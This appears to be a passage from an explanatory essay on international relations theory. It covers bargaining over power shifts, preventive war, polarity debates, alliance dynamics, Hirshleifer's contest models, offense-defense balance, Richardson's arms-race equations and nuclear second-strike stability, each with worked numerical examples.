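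Chadefaux models two states that can bargain over military capabilities separately from the territory they value, and proves that they always avoid war, however large or fast the expected shift in power. He concludes that a shift in power can't by itself explain a war between two states, and that one also has to explain why they didn't negotiate over the shift.

Chadefaux finds that states have often chosen to limit their own power. The Duke of Choiseul, a minister of Louis XV, kept the French fleet at about two thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. At the Washington naval conference of 1922, the United States agreed to scrap ships it had already built and others it was still building, although it could have outbuilt every other country. Chadefaux also counts the first partition of Poland as an example, though there the great powers bargained with a third state's land.

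The later history of these cases is less encouraging. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and attacked the American fleet seven years later. France ordered its troops back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and was at war within a week. In reply to a related worry, Chadefaux argues that successes are undercounted, because many states choose not to build weapons that would alarm their neighbours. This is plausible, but nobody can count the weapons programmes that governments never started.

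Several things can stop the bargain:

- Some power can't be handed over in the right amount. Morale and military skill are hard to give away, and a state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon.
- Growth may be valuable for its own sake. China is unlikely to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. When wealth and power are the same thing, war can return if one state cares more about the future than the other. The worst combination is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one, which won't give up anything today for the sake of peace later.
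- A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others. Chadefaux shows in a simple three-state game that this can make war the better choice. A treaty that limits everyone at once should help, as the Washington treaty did with five navies.
- Leaders may pay for it at home. A gunman shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after his government had signed another naval treaty, and a new leader can always abandon the policy.

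### Arming that a rival cannot see

A bargain over power also requires each side to know what the other is building. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that getting this knowledge is the main difficulty. States choose whether to arm. If state B can see state A arming and would attack to stop it, A has good reason not to start, so the threat of preventive war prevents both the arming and the war.

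The outcome is very different if B can't see whether A is arming. Suppose A loses 5 by running a secret weapons programme and takes 40 from B if it succeeds. B can stop the programme with a preventive war, in which B loses 10. For simplicity, assume the war does A no harm beyond wasting the programme. If B expected A to arm, it would attack, so A wouldn't arm. But then B wouldn't attack, so A would arm. In equilibrium, both therefore act unpredictably. A arms a quarter of the time, which makes B's expected loss from waiting exactly 10, and B attacks seven eighths of the time. Three quarters of B's attacks happen when A has no programme.

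Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Other explanations for the war include mistakes by the intelligence services and a wish to remove Saddam Hussein whether or not he had such a programme. But their theory explains how reasonable choices on both sides could lead to a preventive war against a state without one.

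Imperfect inspections can prevent this. In the example, A gives up the programme if B has more than a seven in eight chance of detecting it in time, even if B never attacks without evidence. If war also hurt A, less reliable inspections would be enough.

### What makes a shift survivable

When power grows slowly, inspectors have time to find a weapons programme and rivals have time to adjust their terms. If power is also divisible, rivals can adjust by small amounts, so that not everything depends on one mountain pass or one weapon. These advantages reinforce each other. A navy is a good subject for a treaty because ships take years to build, are hard to hide, and can be scrapped one at a time.

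An outside guarantee can help when a shift is too large for that. In the two-period example, A's chance of victory is about to reach 0.8. If a third state promises to defend B tomorrow, and its help would reduce A's chance to 0.5, B can wait as long as it believes the third state is at least one third likely to keep its promise. A's average chance is then no more than 0.7. A guarantee can therefore avert a preventive war without being very reliable, although this also depends on how much strength the guarantor could add to B's side.

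France looked for such a guarantee in 1919. It had won the war, but Germany had more people and more industry, and would probably recover. French leaders wanted to detach the Rhineland from Germany, but gave this up in return for British and American promises to defend France. The US Senate never approved the American treaty, and the British promise lapsed with it.

After the Second World War, France tried to regulate the sources of German power as well. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put both countries' coal and steel under a common High Authority, which could inspect and fine but had no force of its own. Chadefaux thinks its monitoring mattered most, because it would have given the other members early warning if a country diverted steel to rearmament. France and Germany have been at peace ever since, but American troops have also stayed in Germany the whole time, so it is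 hard to know how much the Community contributed.

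## Does it matter how many powers there are and who is aligned with whom?

France and Germany were two of about half a dozen great powers when they went to war in 1914. By 1951 the United States and the Soviet Union were far more powerful than the rest, and their rivalry kept American troops in Germany. So peace between France and Germany may have had less to do with their agreement to pool coal and steel than with the number of leading powers. In the 1960s political scientists began a long debate about whether two leading powers are safer than several.

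### More powers make more pairs

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argue that a system is more stable with several powers. They call a system stable if it is likely that no nation will dominate it, most members will survive and no large war will break out.

A system of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With only two powers, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other. With more, two powers that quarrel over one issue may need each other on another, and outsiders can mediate. Each power also has n − 1 others to watch. If it divides its attention evenly, each gets a share of 1/(n − 1), and Deutsch and Singer think a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before a conflict between them can escalate.

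But every pair of powers can also go to war. Suppose each of n powers divides its attention equally among the others, and a pair's risk of war is proportional to the share of attention that one member pays to the other. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each share is 1/(n − 1), so the risk for the whole system is proportional to n/2, which grows with the number of powers. If a war instead needs attention from both sides, a pair's risk is proportional to the product of the two shares. The total is then proportional to n/(2(n − 1)), which falls as the number of powers grows.

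| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Wars, if one side's attention is enough | Wars, if both sides' attention is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

The last two columns are multiples of the risk with two powers. One side can start a deliberate attack alone, since the victim has to pay attention once it starts. Crises that both sides contribute to are closer to the last column. Even in the fourth column, each member's risk of being at war stays the same, because the extra wars are spread across more members.

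The argument about attention was partly about arms races. Suppose a state with one rival adds 120 units of arms for every 100 the rival adds, so the race accelerates. With two rivals, the state gives each half as much attention and adds only 60 units for every 100 that either one adds, so a race between any two of the three states dies out. But if all three are arming against each other, each state responds to both rivals, adding 120 units in total when each rival adds 100, and the race accelerates as before.

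Deutsch and Singer thought that systems of several powers destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than tightly bipolar ones. Their historical evidence includes Arnold Toynbee's account of the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527.

### The case for two

Waltz, who was concerned with peace between the great powers, took the other side. He thought divided attention led to miscalculation. With two superpowers, each knows where the danger comes from and can meet it by its own effort. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw. It could do so without endangering itself because its safety from the Soviet Union didn't depend on them. The Soviet Union lost China as an ally a few years later but remained a superpower.

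Waltz thought the weakness of a two-power world was overreaction. Because no other state can stop its rival, each superpower treats its rival's small gains in distant places as its own concern. He considered this a lesser evil than miscalculation because it led only to extra spending and limited wars. Those limited wars killed millions of people in Korea and Vietnam, so "peace" here means that the two superpowers didn't fight each other. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) doubt that the number of powers explains the overreaction. They argue that a superpower has little reason to fight hard for small allies it doesn't need, and they attribute the overreaction to domestic politics and mistaken perceptions.

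Three great powers may be more prone to major war than either two or many. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that a trio has three pairs that can fight, that any two can overwhelm the third, and that the victim has no fourth power to turn to. Wagner found that three is in one sense the most stable number. But Wagner is mostly concerned with whether states survive, and Motin with wars that involve most of the great powers and put at least one of them at risk. Three powers that kept attacking and rescuing one another would fit both accounts.

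Motin studies the successor kingdoms of Alexander's empire in the third century BC and two periods of Chinese history, the Three Kingdoms and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties. Both Chinese three-power systems ended with a single state ruling China, in 280 and 589, which counts against the view that three powers will preserve one another.

### Chain gangs and passed bucks

If A, B and C hold 45, 30 and 25 units, B has to save C even if C started the war, because A would have 70 units if it took C's. C can therefore take risks that endanger B, and B can't restrain it by threatening to stay out. Political scientists call this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together who all fall if one walks off a cliff. A superpower with 100 units isn't bound in this way to an ally with 5, because it can do without the ally.

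In July 1914 Austria-Hungary was the only great power Germany could rely on. After a Bosnian Serb shot the Austrian heir, Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary whatever it did, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilized to protect Serbia. German plans for a war with Russia began with an attack on France, Russia's ally, through Belgium, which brought Britain into the war a week after Austria-Hungary's declaration.

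In the 1930s the powers opposed to Germany made the opposite mistake, each hoping that another would take on the burden of stopping it. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. France was allied with Czechoslovakia, but in 1938 it joined Britain at Munich in letting Germany annex the Czech borderlands. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and left Britain and France to fight him. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union a year later.

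Waltz used both cases as evidence against having several great powers. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory which allows for either mistake can't tell anyone which to expect. They add one more variable, whether governments believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage:

- If attackers are likely to win quickly, an ally may fall before help arrives. A state has to join at once, and it expects a short war. This produces chain gangs.
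- If defenders are likely to hold out, an ally can look after itself for a while, and fighting is slow and expensive. A state does better to wait while the others exhaust each other. This produces buck-passing.

Governments expected quick victories in 1914, but the war turned into four years of trench warfare. They then expected the next war to be fought in trenches too, but France collapsed in 1940. Christensen and Snyder trace these errors to relations between soldiers and civilian leaders and to the lessons of earlier wars. Their theory fits both cases well, but they designed it to explain them, so the fit is weak evidence that it would predict a third.

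### One dominant power

William Wohlforth argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999) that a world with one leading power is the safest. After the Soviet collapse, the United States led by so much in economic, military and technological power that no state could doubt who would win a fight for leadership. He argued that this removed rivalry for first place as a cause of war. A coalition against the United States was also unlikely, because the states in Europe and Asia that would have to form it had more to fear from their neighbours than from a power across an ocean. Wohlforth therefore expected peace among the major powers and a lasting American lead.

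Nuno Monteiro argued in "Unrest Assured" (2011) that a world with only one great power cannot have wars between great powers, so its peacefulness should be judged by its other wars. A weak state at odds with the United States no longer has a rival superpower to protect it, so it has good reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the United States has good reason to attack before it gets them. If the United States instead ignores a region, the states there may fight one another. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War, in places including Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

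Monteiro's count is consistent with Wohlforth's claim about peace among the major powers, but it shows that such peace does little to ensure peace for everyone else. The count is less convincing as evidence about unipolarity itself, since another American president might not have invaded Iraq in 2003.

A dominant power's friends may also be temporary. Wang (2025), in *War, Politics, and the Rise of Nations*, models a superpower, S, and two equal weaker states, A and B. Winners take the losers' wealth, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the strength in the fight. Suppose S is three times as strong as A or B, and cultural differences don't weaken any alliance. By Wang's formulas, what happens depends on how much wealth each has left after paying for arms:

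- If S is less than twice as wealthy as each of the others, it attacks both.
- If it is between two and six times as wealthy, it allies with one of them against the other.
- If it is more than six times as wealthy, A and B combine against it.

Near these thresholds, a small change in wealth can reverse an alliance. Wang calls the order stable as long as A and B would rather side with S than combine against it, even though S attacks at least one of them in every such case. So "stable" here describes the hierarchy, which can persist through constant war.

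### Counting the wars

Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, compared the two sides' predictions with the major powers' wars from 1815 to 1965. He counted the system as bipolar when the two strongest powers held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By that rule, the system was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years. Wars were therefore, if anything, slightly rarer under multipolarity, but they were larger. Three quarters of the wars in multipolar years were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three quarters of those in bipolar years were of low magnitude.

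This apparent compromise between Waltz and his critics depends on Wayman's rule for counting a year as bipolar. The Cold War accounts for only 20 of those 150 years, so about four fifths of his bipolar years come from before 1945, when most historians would count five or more great powers. Neither Waltz nor Deutsch and Singer would have called Bismarck's Europe bipolar. Wayman also says that the difference in the size of wars shrinks somewhat if he uses different cutoffs.

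Under the usual classification, there is far too little history to tell whether the number of powers matters. Since 1815 the world has had one long multipolar period, one bipolar period and one unipolar period. Two general wars broke out among the great powers in the 130 years before the Cold War. If such wars came at random at that rate, and having two superpowers made no difference, a stretch of 46 years, roughly the length of the Cold War, would have about an even chance of passing without one. The absence of a third world war is therefore only weak evidence that having two superpowers helped. Nuclear weapons also arrived at the same time as the two superpowers, so even a longer peace wouldn't have shown which of them caused it.

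Researchers could add smaller wars or older systems, but either would bring new disputes about what to count. American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War, but it was a great-power war only if China was a great power in 1950. Scholars disagree even about how many great powers exist today. Motin counts three (the United States, China and Russia), while others he cites count two or one.

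### Two powers or two camps

Scholars disagree partly because they use "bipolar" to mean two different things. Wayman separates the number of leading powers from the number of camps they form. In the Second World War, several great powers fought in two camps. In the early 1950s there were two superpowers and two camps, and by the early 1970s the camps had loosened but the two superpowers remained. Across the whole period, his measures of powers and camps are almost uncorrelated. Waltz could therefore be right that two leading powers are safer than several, and Deutsch and Singer could also be right that two tight camps are dangerous.

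Looser alliances were followed by less war in the twentieth century but more war in the nineteenth. Governments also make and break alliances because they expect war, so neither pattern shows what alliances cause. The results also depend on which states are counted. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found more war in the twentieth century when there were more pairs of blocs, but he included minor powers. Wayman points out that in 1960 a bloc consisting of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did.

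Structural balance theory, which comes from psychology, explains why two camps might form. It treats a group as a network in which each tie is friendly (+) or hostile (−). Under its rules, a friend's friend is a friend, a friend's enemy is an enemy, and an enemy's enemy is a friend. A triangle of ties is balanced, meaning it obeys these rules, if multiplying its three signs gives a plus. Three mutual friends are balanced, and so are two friends with a common enemy. Three mutual enemies are unbalanced, because any two of them have a reason to unite against the third.

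If every pair has a tie and every triangle is balanced, the network consists of at most two camps. For any state X, two friends of X must be friends with each other, two enemies of X must also be friends with each other, and a friend of X must be an enemy of each of X's enemies. So X and its friends form one camp, and X's enemies form the other.

This kind of balance doesn't depend on equal power, and it doesn't bring peace. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, which moved Europe closer to two consistent camps, but a general war still broke out in 1914. Italy was allied with Austria-Hungary but also wanted Austrian territory. It stayed neutral in 1914 and changed sides in 1915, much as the theory would suggest. Two camps also have the most hostile pairs between them when they have equal numbers of members. Six powers have nine hostile pairs if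 they split three against three, but only five if five of them unite against one.

### Dividing power between enemies and friends

Zhang and colleagues' power-allocation game combines a network like this with the distribution of power. In the game, a country is precarious if the attacks on it exactly match its defence, which includes its own attacks on enemies. The game models countries' security but doesn't predict whether they fight.

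Suppose three countries, A, B and C, are all enemies of one another and have 10 units each. If each keeps its units at home, all three are safe, but this isn't an equilibrium because A can send its 10 units against B, which makes B precarious and leaves A as safe as before. In any group of mutual enemies, the strongest country can do the same to another member, so they can never all be safe in equilibrium.

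The three countries do have an equilibrium in which each sends 5 units against each of the others. Each country's 10 units then equal the total attacks against it, so all are precarious. None can do better, because neither of its enemies is safe. In general, if three countries have powers p1, p2 and p3, and none is stronger than the other two combined, the first two should each send (p1 + p2 − p3)/2 against the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which all are precarious also exists for any larger number of mutual enemies, as long as none is stronger than all the others combined.

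If one country is stronger than all the others combined, it is the only safe one in every equilibrium. If three countries have powers of 10, 4 and 3, the strongest can match both enemies' full strength and have 3 units left. This result resembles Monteiro's complaint about unipolarity, except that the United States had many allies and the dominant country in this theorem has none.

Equal powers also allow an equilibrium with a single survivor, like the earlier one with powers of 8, 6 and 4. B and C spend all 10 units on each other while A sends 5 against each. B could turn all its power on A, but that would weaken one enemy while making the other safe. A is safe only because B and C are fighting each other. Li and Morse (2018), in *The Power Allocation Game on A Network*, compare such outcomes in an earlier version of the game to the strategy of Catherine the Great, who said in 1791 that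 she wanted Austria and Prussia busy with France "to have my hands free". Russia invaded Poland the next year.

The safer equilibrium is harder to find when there are more countries. Three mutual enemies have only one set of matching attacks that uses up everyone's power, but four equally powerful ones have many. If each has 10 units, A and B could spend all 10 on each other while C and D do the same. Or A and B could exchange 4, as could C and D, while every other pair exchanges 3. If A and B follow the first plan and C and D the second, A and B each face attacks of 16 with only 10 units. Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, studies a similar game and finds that states seeking security tend towards matching allocations that leave them all equally insecure, but that many powers reach such allocations less easily than two. This supports Waltz's argument, although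 the finding concerns security in peacetime.

Friendships affect which countries are safe. Suppose A and B become friends and remain enemies of C, still with 10 units each. C sends all its units against A, A sends all its units against C, and B keeps its units at home. A and C are then precarious, and B is safe. B could put C in danger by joining in, but it has no reason to, because in this game a country gains as much from a precarious enemy as from one in danger.

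A country in this game will also abandon one friend if that lets it weaken two enemies without making itself less safe. Germany in 1914 could not have treated Austria-Hungary that way, because losing its ally would have left it weaker in the next crisis. The basic game leaves out this consideration because it has no later crises.

### How well the game predicts

For their Second World War test, Zhang and colleagues took friendships and enmities from records of alliances and military disputes, and power from the Composite Index of National Capability. For each year from 1939 to 1945, they ran the game from 10,000 random starting points and calculated how often each country avoided danger. If a country avoided it less than half the time, they predicted war on its territory the following year. Their predictions were right 76.8 per cent of the time on average.

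That is hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler rule would have done. Wars last for years, so someone who predicted that every country at war in 1941 would still be at war in 1942 would also have been right very often. Zhang and colleagues compare their result with the 60 to 75 per cent that other studies typically achieve, but those studies did not all predict the same thing.

They used the same method for 1955 to 2002 to predict whether a country's GDP would grow the following year, and were right 80.8 per cent of the time. But most economies grow in most years. If GDP rose in 80 per cent of cases, always predicting growth would have been about as accurate as using the game.

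They also simulated random networks of 100 countries in which safe countries gain power and endangered ones lose it. When ties were few and mostly friendly, among networks with the same number of hostile ties, those closer to structural balance ended with more power per country and less inequality. This result concerns prosperity, and it partly reflects the model's assumption that safety makes countries grow. The growth data would support that assumption better if they showed that the same country grew faster in safe years than in dangerous ones.

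## How do weapons and the returns to fighting decide whether several powers can last?

In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a safe country grows automatically. Real states have to choose between armies and production, because workers who serve in the army can't also build factories. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, builds an economic model around this choice. He describes anarchy as a spontaneous order but finds it fragile. It lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into hierarchy, or into a formless condition he calls amorphy.

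Anarchy counts as lasting when several actors survive and their shares of the resources stabilize, even if they fight the whole time.

### Fighting over the means to fight

Suppose two actors hold shares p1 and p2 of all resources and put efforts F1 and F2 into fighting. The contest formula is

p1 / p2 = (F1 / F2)^m.

The exponent m measures decisiveness. An actor that fights four times as hard as its rival holds twice as many resources if m is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if m is 2. The formula here divides resources, while Polborn and Polborn use the same kind of formula for the chance of winning a battle.

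The actors fight with the resources they hold, so gains can compound. Suppose two actors always devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and one starts with 20 per cent more. Its effort is also 20 per cent greater, and the ratio of their shares in the next round is 1.2^m. If m is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 10 per cent, then to 5, and eventually disappears. If m is 1.5, the lead grows to 31 per cent, then to 51. After five rounds the leader has four times as much as its rival, and after eight it has more than a hundred times as much.

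Coexistence therefore requires m to be below 1. When m is 1, a lead stays the same if both actors spend the same fraction, but an actor that spends slightly more gains in every round until its rival has almost nothing. In Polborn and Polborn's model, no actor was safe even when m was low, because weak actors gambled on fights that eliminated the loser, whereas a single defeat in Hirshleifer's model only shifts the shares.

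Trenches and machine guns kept decisiveness low on the western front for most of the First World War, so attackers with far more men and shells often gained only a few kilometres. In 1940, Germany used tanks and aircraft to turn a breakthrough at one point into the defeat of France.

### The price of a balance that lasts

Hirshleifer's assumptions also determine how much the actors spend on fighting:

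1. Actor i spends a fraction f_i of its resources on fighting and the rest on production. Its fighting effort is f_i p_i, and its income is (1 − f_i)p_i.
2. Put these efforts into the contest formula and collect the shares on one side. Once the shares have settled, p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^k, where k = m/(1 − m).
3. If actor i raises f_i by 1 per cent, its share rises by about k(1 − p_i) per cent, but the fraction it has left for production falls by about f_i/(1 − f_i) per cent. Its income is highest when these two are equal.
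4. With N equal actors, each share is 1/N, so f/(1 − f) = k(N − 1)/N. Solving for f gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m).

Each actor is then left with (1 − m)/(N − m) of the total as income. The last column of the table is for a case with 100 units of resources, where an actor needs an income of 10 to survive.

| Decisiveness (m) | Spent on fighting, two actors | Spent on fighting, ten actors | Most actors that can survive |
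| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 11% | 18% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 67% | 78% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 89% | 1 |

In the last row, m is below 1 and the shares would settle, but even two actors would put so much of their resources into fighting that neither could survive on the rest. Ten actors could survive if nobody fought.

So a balance can persist and still be very wasteful. Ten equal actors with m at 0.5 spend nearly half of their resources on efforts that cancel out. If they all spent half as much, they would keep the same shares and be richer, but any one of them would then gain by returning to its old level.

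The actors don't have to be equally good at fighting. If each unit of one actor's effort counts double and m is 0.5, the stronger actor ends up with about 60 per cent of the resources and the weaker with 40. The weaker one makes up some of the difference by spending a larger fraction of its resources on fighting. With m at 0.9, the split is 87 to 13. The weaker actor then spends almost nine tenths of its share on fighting and has an income of about 1.5 out of 100, so it survives only if it needs very little.

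The requirement that m be below 1 arises because winnings can be used for more fighting. *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, by the economist Michelle Garfinkel (2004), models a contest over a prize that can't be used this way. With m equal to 1, there is an equilibrium in which all the contestants take part, but they still waste resources on fighting. For a prize of 100, two individuals together spend 50 and ten spend 90, so each of the ten gains only 1 on average.

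Alliances can reduce this waste because each member bears the full burden of its own effort but shares any prize with its partners, so it leaves some of the fighting to them. By Michelle Garfinkel's formulas, four individuals fighting separately for a prize of 100 spend a total of 75, while two pairs spend only 12.5 fighting each other. The winning pair then wastes half of the prize fighting over how to divide it, but each person's average gain still rises from 6.25 to about 9.4. Buck-passing weakened Hitler's opponents, but here everyone gains from it because all sides do it.

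Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that free riding can overturn Hirshleifer's result. If the contestants are groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to others, fighting and production can continue side by side even with decisiveness (m) above 1 and strict income requirements, although the equilibrium gets easier to upset as decisiveness rises. States are groups too, but they can use taxes and conscription to make people contribute, so they presumably fall between the two models.

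Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, raises a different objection, that Hirshleifer considers only violent anarchy. When people lose a lot by fighting, they have reason to agree on rules and arbitrators. Medieval merchants ran their own courts, which relied on the threat that others would stop trading with anyone who ignored a ruling. One fish merchant, John of Homing, sold herring that turned out to contain sticklebacks and rotten fish, and he made good the loss rather than face ostracism. Dowd agrees that violent anarchy is fragile, but thinks it can turn into peaceful anarchy.

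His examples show that order doesn't always need a ruler. But a fish merchant needs the other merchants much more than they need him, which often isn't true of the strongest state in a system. States that settle disputes peacefully also usually keep armies in case the next settlement fails, so they may still pay much of the cost shown in the table.

### When one state's safety is another's danger

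Hirshleifer's formula treats both sides alike, but some weapons and terrain favour the attacker and others favour the defender. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used this difference to explain when the security dilemma is severe. In this dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself can make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. They arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer.

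Suppose an attacker needs r units of forces for every unit the defender has. A is safe if B has less than r times A's forces, and B is safe if A has less than r times B's. Both can be safe only if r is above 1. If r is 3, A with 25 units and B with 10 are both safe, although their forces are far from equal. If r is 0.8 and both have 10 units, neither is safe despite having equal forces, because either can defeat the other by attacking. A can protect itself by building up to 13 units, but that makes B's position even worse.

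Jervis's other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The two together give four situations:

| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forces look alike | Most dangerous: states can protect themselves only with forces that threaten others | States can be safe together, but may misread each other |
| Forces look different | Aggressors give themselves away, but peaceful states are easy to attack | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

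The main objection is that few real cases may fit the bottom row. At the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1932, governments tried to ban offensive weapons but couldn't agree on which weapons those were. In 1973 Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect an army that was attacking across the Suez Canal.

States' intentions may be hard to judge even when their offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, explains that offensive realists, who expect states to seek power whenever they can, see no hope in signalling through military posture, because aggressors have reasons to mislead. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, reaches the narrower conclusion that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only if offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither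 attackers nor defenders have the advantage. When defenders have the advantage, every kind of state buys defensive forces, so buying them reveals little. When attackers have it, a state that gives up offensive forces endangers itself.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to critics who say that nobody agrees on how to define or measure the balance. They define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. Because this definition considers only the result of the whole campaign, it doesn't require deciding whether a tank is offensive. Governments still have to estimate that result before fighting, and Christensen and Snyder's cases of 1914 and 1940 show that their estimates can be badly wrong.

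It is also unclear whether a greater advantage for attackers always makes states worse off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defenders have a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when neither side has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending and any war is large. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter, smaller and less damaging. This result concerns the states' welfare rather than the likelihood of peace, and a quick conquest may still do serious harm to people in the defeated state.

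### What changes when both sides build more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio of forces an attacker needs can change as both sides invest more. An attacker that needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences may not need $6 million to defeat $2 million. They write an attack's expected success as F(A, D), where A and D are the two sides' investments, and examine how it changes when both grow in proportion. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, this growth first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

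This is because an attacker can look for gaps. Suppose a program contains 100 security flaws, the attacker and the defender each independently find a share q of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number 100q(1 − q) on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
| --- | --- |
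| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

The attacker and defender always have equal skill and put in equal effort. As both search harder, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender misses very few.

A wall along a border works in a similar way, because an attacker can go around one that covers only half the border. In 1940 Germany avoided the strongest part of France's Maginot Line, which didn't extend along the Belgian border. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France's defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was one reason France hadn't extended the line. But French commanders also misjudged where the main attack would come, and more money might not have prevented that mistake.

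Two states can keep the same ratio of forces and the same kinds of weapons and still become more or less safe as they both arm. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this pattern applies to missile defence but think it may apply to drone swarms. They expect progress in AI and robotics to increase the number of weapons that states deploy and the number of software flaws that they can find. Whether finding more flaws helps defenders depends partly on how quickly they fix them.

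### Arms races that stop and arms races that don't

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to work out when states stop adding arms. If x and y are two rivals' levels of arms, his equations are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, a and b how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g and h its grievances or ambitions. If the second state adds one unit, the first eventually adds k/a units, and the second responds to those with (k/a)(l/b) units. The responses get smaller each time if that product is below 1, so the race settles if

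ab > kl.

For example, suppose k and l are 2, a and b are 3, and g and h are 10. Both sides then settle at 10 units, where the pressure to add arms (2 × 10 + 10) equals the restraint (3 × 10). If k and l rise to 3 and a and b fall to 2, two states that start with 10 units each add 20 a year at first, and the rate then increases. A race that settles can also leave the two sides with different levels. If g is 20 and h is 5 in the first example, they end with 14 and 11 units.

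A third rival can keep an arms race from settling, which was the problem with Deutsch and Singer's argument about such races. If the pressure from each opponent (k) is 2 and the restraint on each state (a) is 3, two states reach a limit. With three states, each faces two opponents, and their combined pressure (2 × 2 = 4) exceeds the restraint.

Richardson's condition is about whether arms levels persist. A race can settle at levels that leave one state able to conquer the other, and a race that never settles may end in bankruptcy instead of war. He fitted his equations to the military budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, from 1909 to 1913. When the yearly increases in the combined budget are plotted against its size, they lie close to a straight line, as the theory requires, but there are only four increases. Richardson thought his equations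 described what people would do if they didn't stop to think, whereas Hirshleifer's actors waste their resources even though they think carefully.

### A force that survives the first strike

Nuclear weapons can make extra arms nearly useless. Suppose A has 1,000 warheads and B has 200, and A can destroy 95 per cent of B's in a surprise attack. B still has 10, enough to destroy ten cities. If A values those cities more than anything it could win, it won't attack, and another 1,000 warheads won't help unless they can find B's last ten. Strategists call B's ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. (Some people have since proposed to deter dangerous AI projects with a different threat, sabotage.)

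Equal arsenals aren't enough for stability unless each side can still retaliate after a first strike. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 warheads at 100 known bases, and two warheads reliably destroy a base. Whoever strikes first can use 200 warheads to destroy all 1,000 of the other's. In a crisis, each has a reason to strike first, if only because the other does too. Britain and France, whose arsenals are far smaller than Russia's, avoid this danger by each always keeping a missile submarine at sea.

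A state that is still building its first few weapons has no such protection, which gives its rivals a motive for preventive war. An established force can also lose its protection if a rival learns to track submarines or shoot down missiles. Missile defences are another case in which a defensive weapon could help an attacker, because if A could intercept B's last ten warheads, A could attack without fear. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit them.

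The superpowers kept building nuclear warheads even after they had forces that could survive an attack, so they evidently did not consider extra warheads useless. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Each side worried that the other might find a way to destroy its forces, and each wanted to be able to hit the other's weapons as well as its cities. The United States also had to reassure allies, who might doubt that it would sacrifice its own cities for theirs.

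### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace after 1945?

The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945. Waltz gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons, and in 1981 he argued that their gradual spread to more states might make the world safer. A state whose nuclear force can survive an attack can protect itself without allies, so it matters less how many powers there are or whether others would help defend it. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations make mistakes, hide them and sometimes prefer to attack, and that more arsenals mean more chances for an accident.

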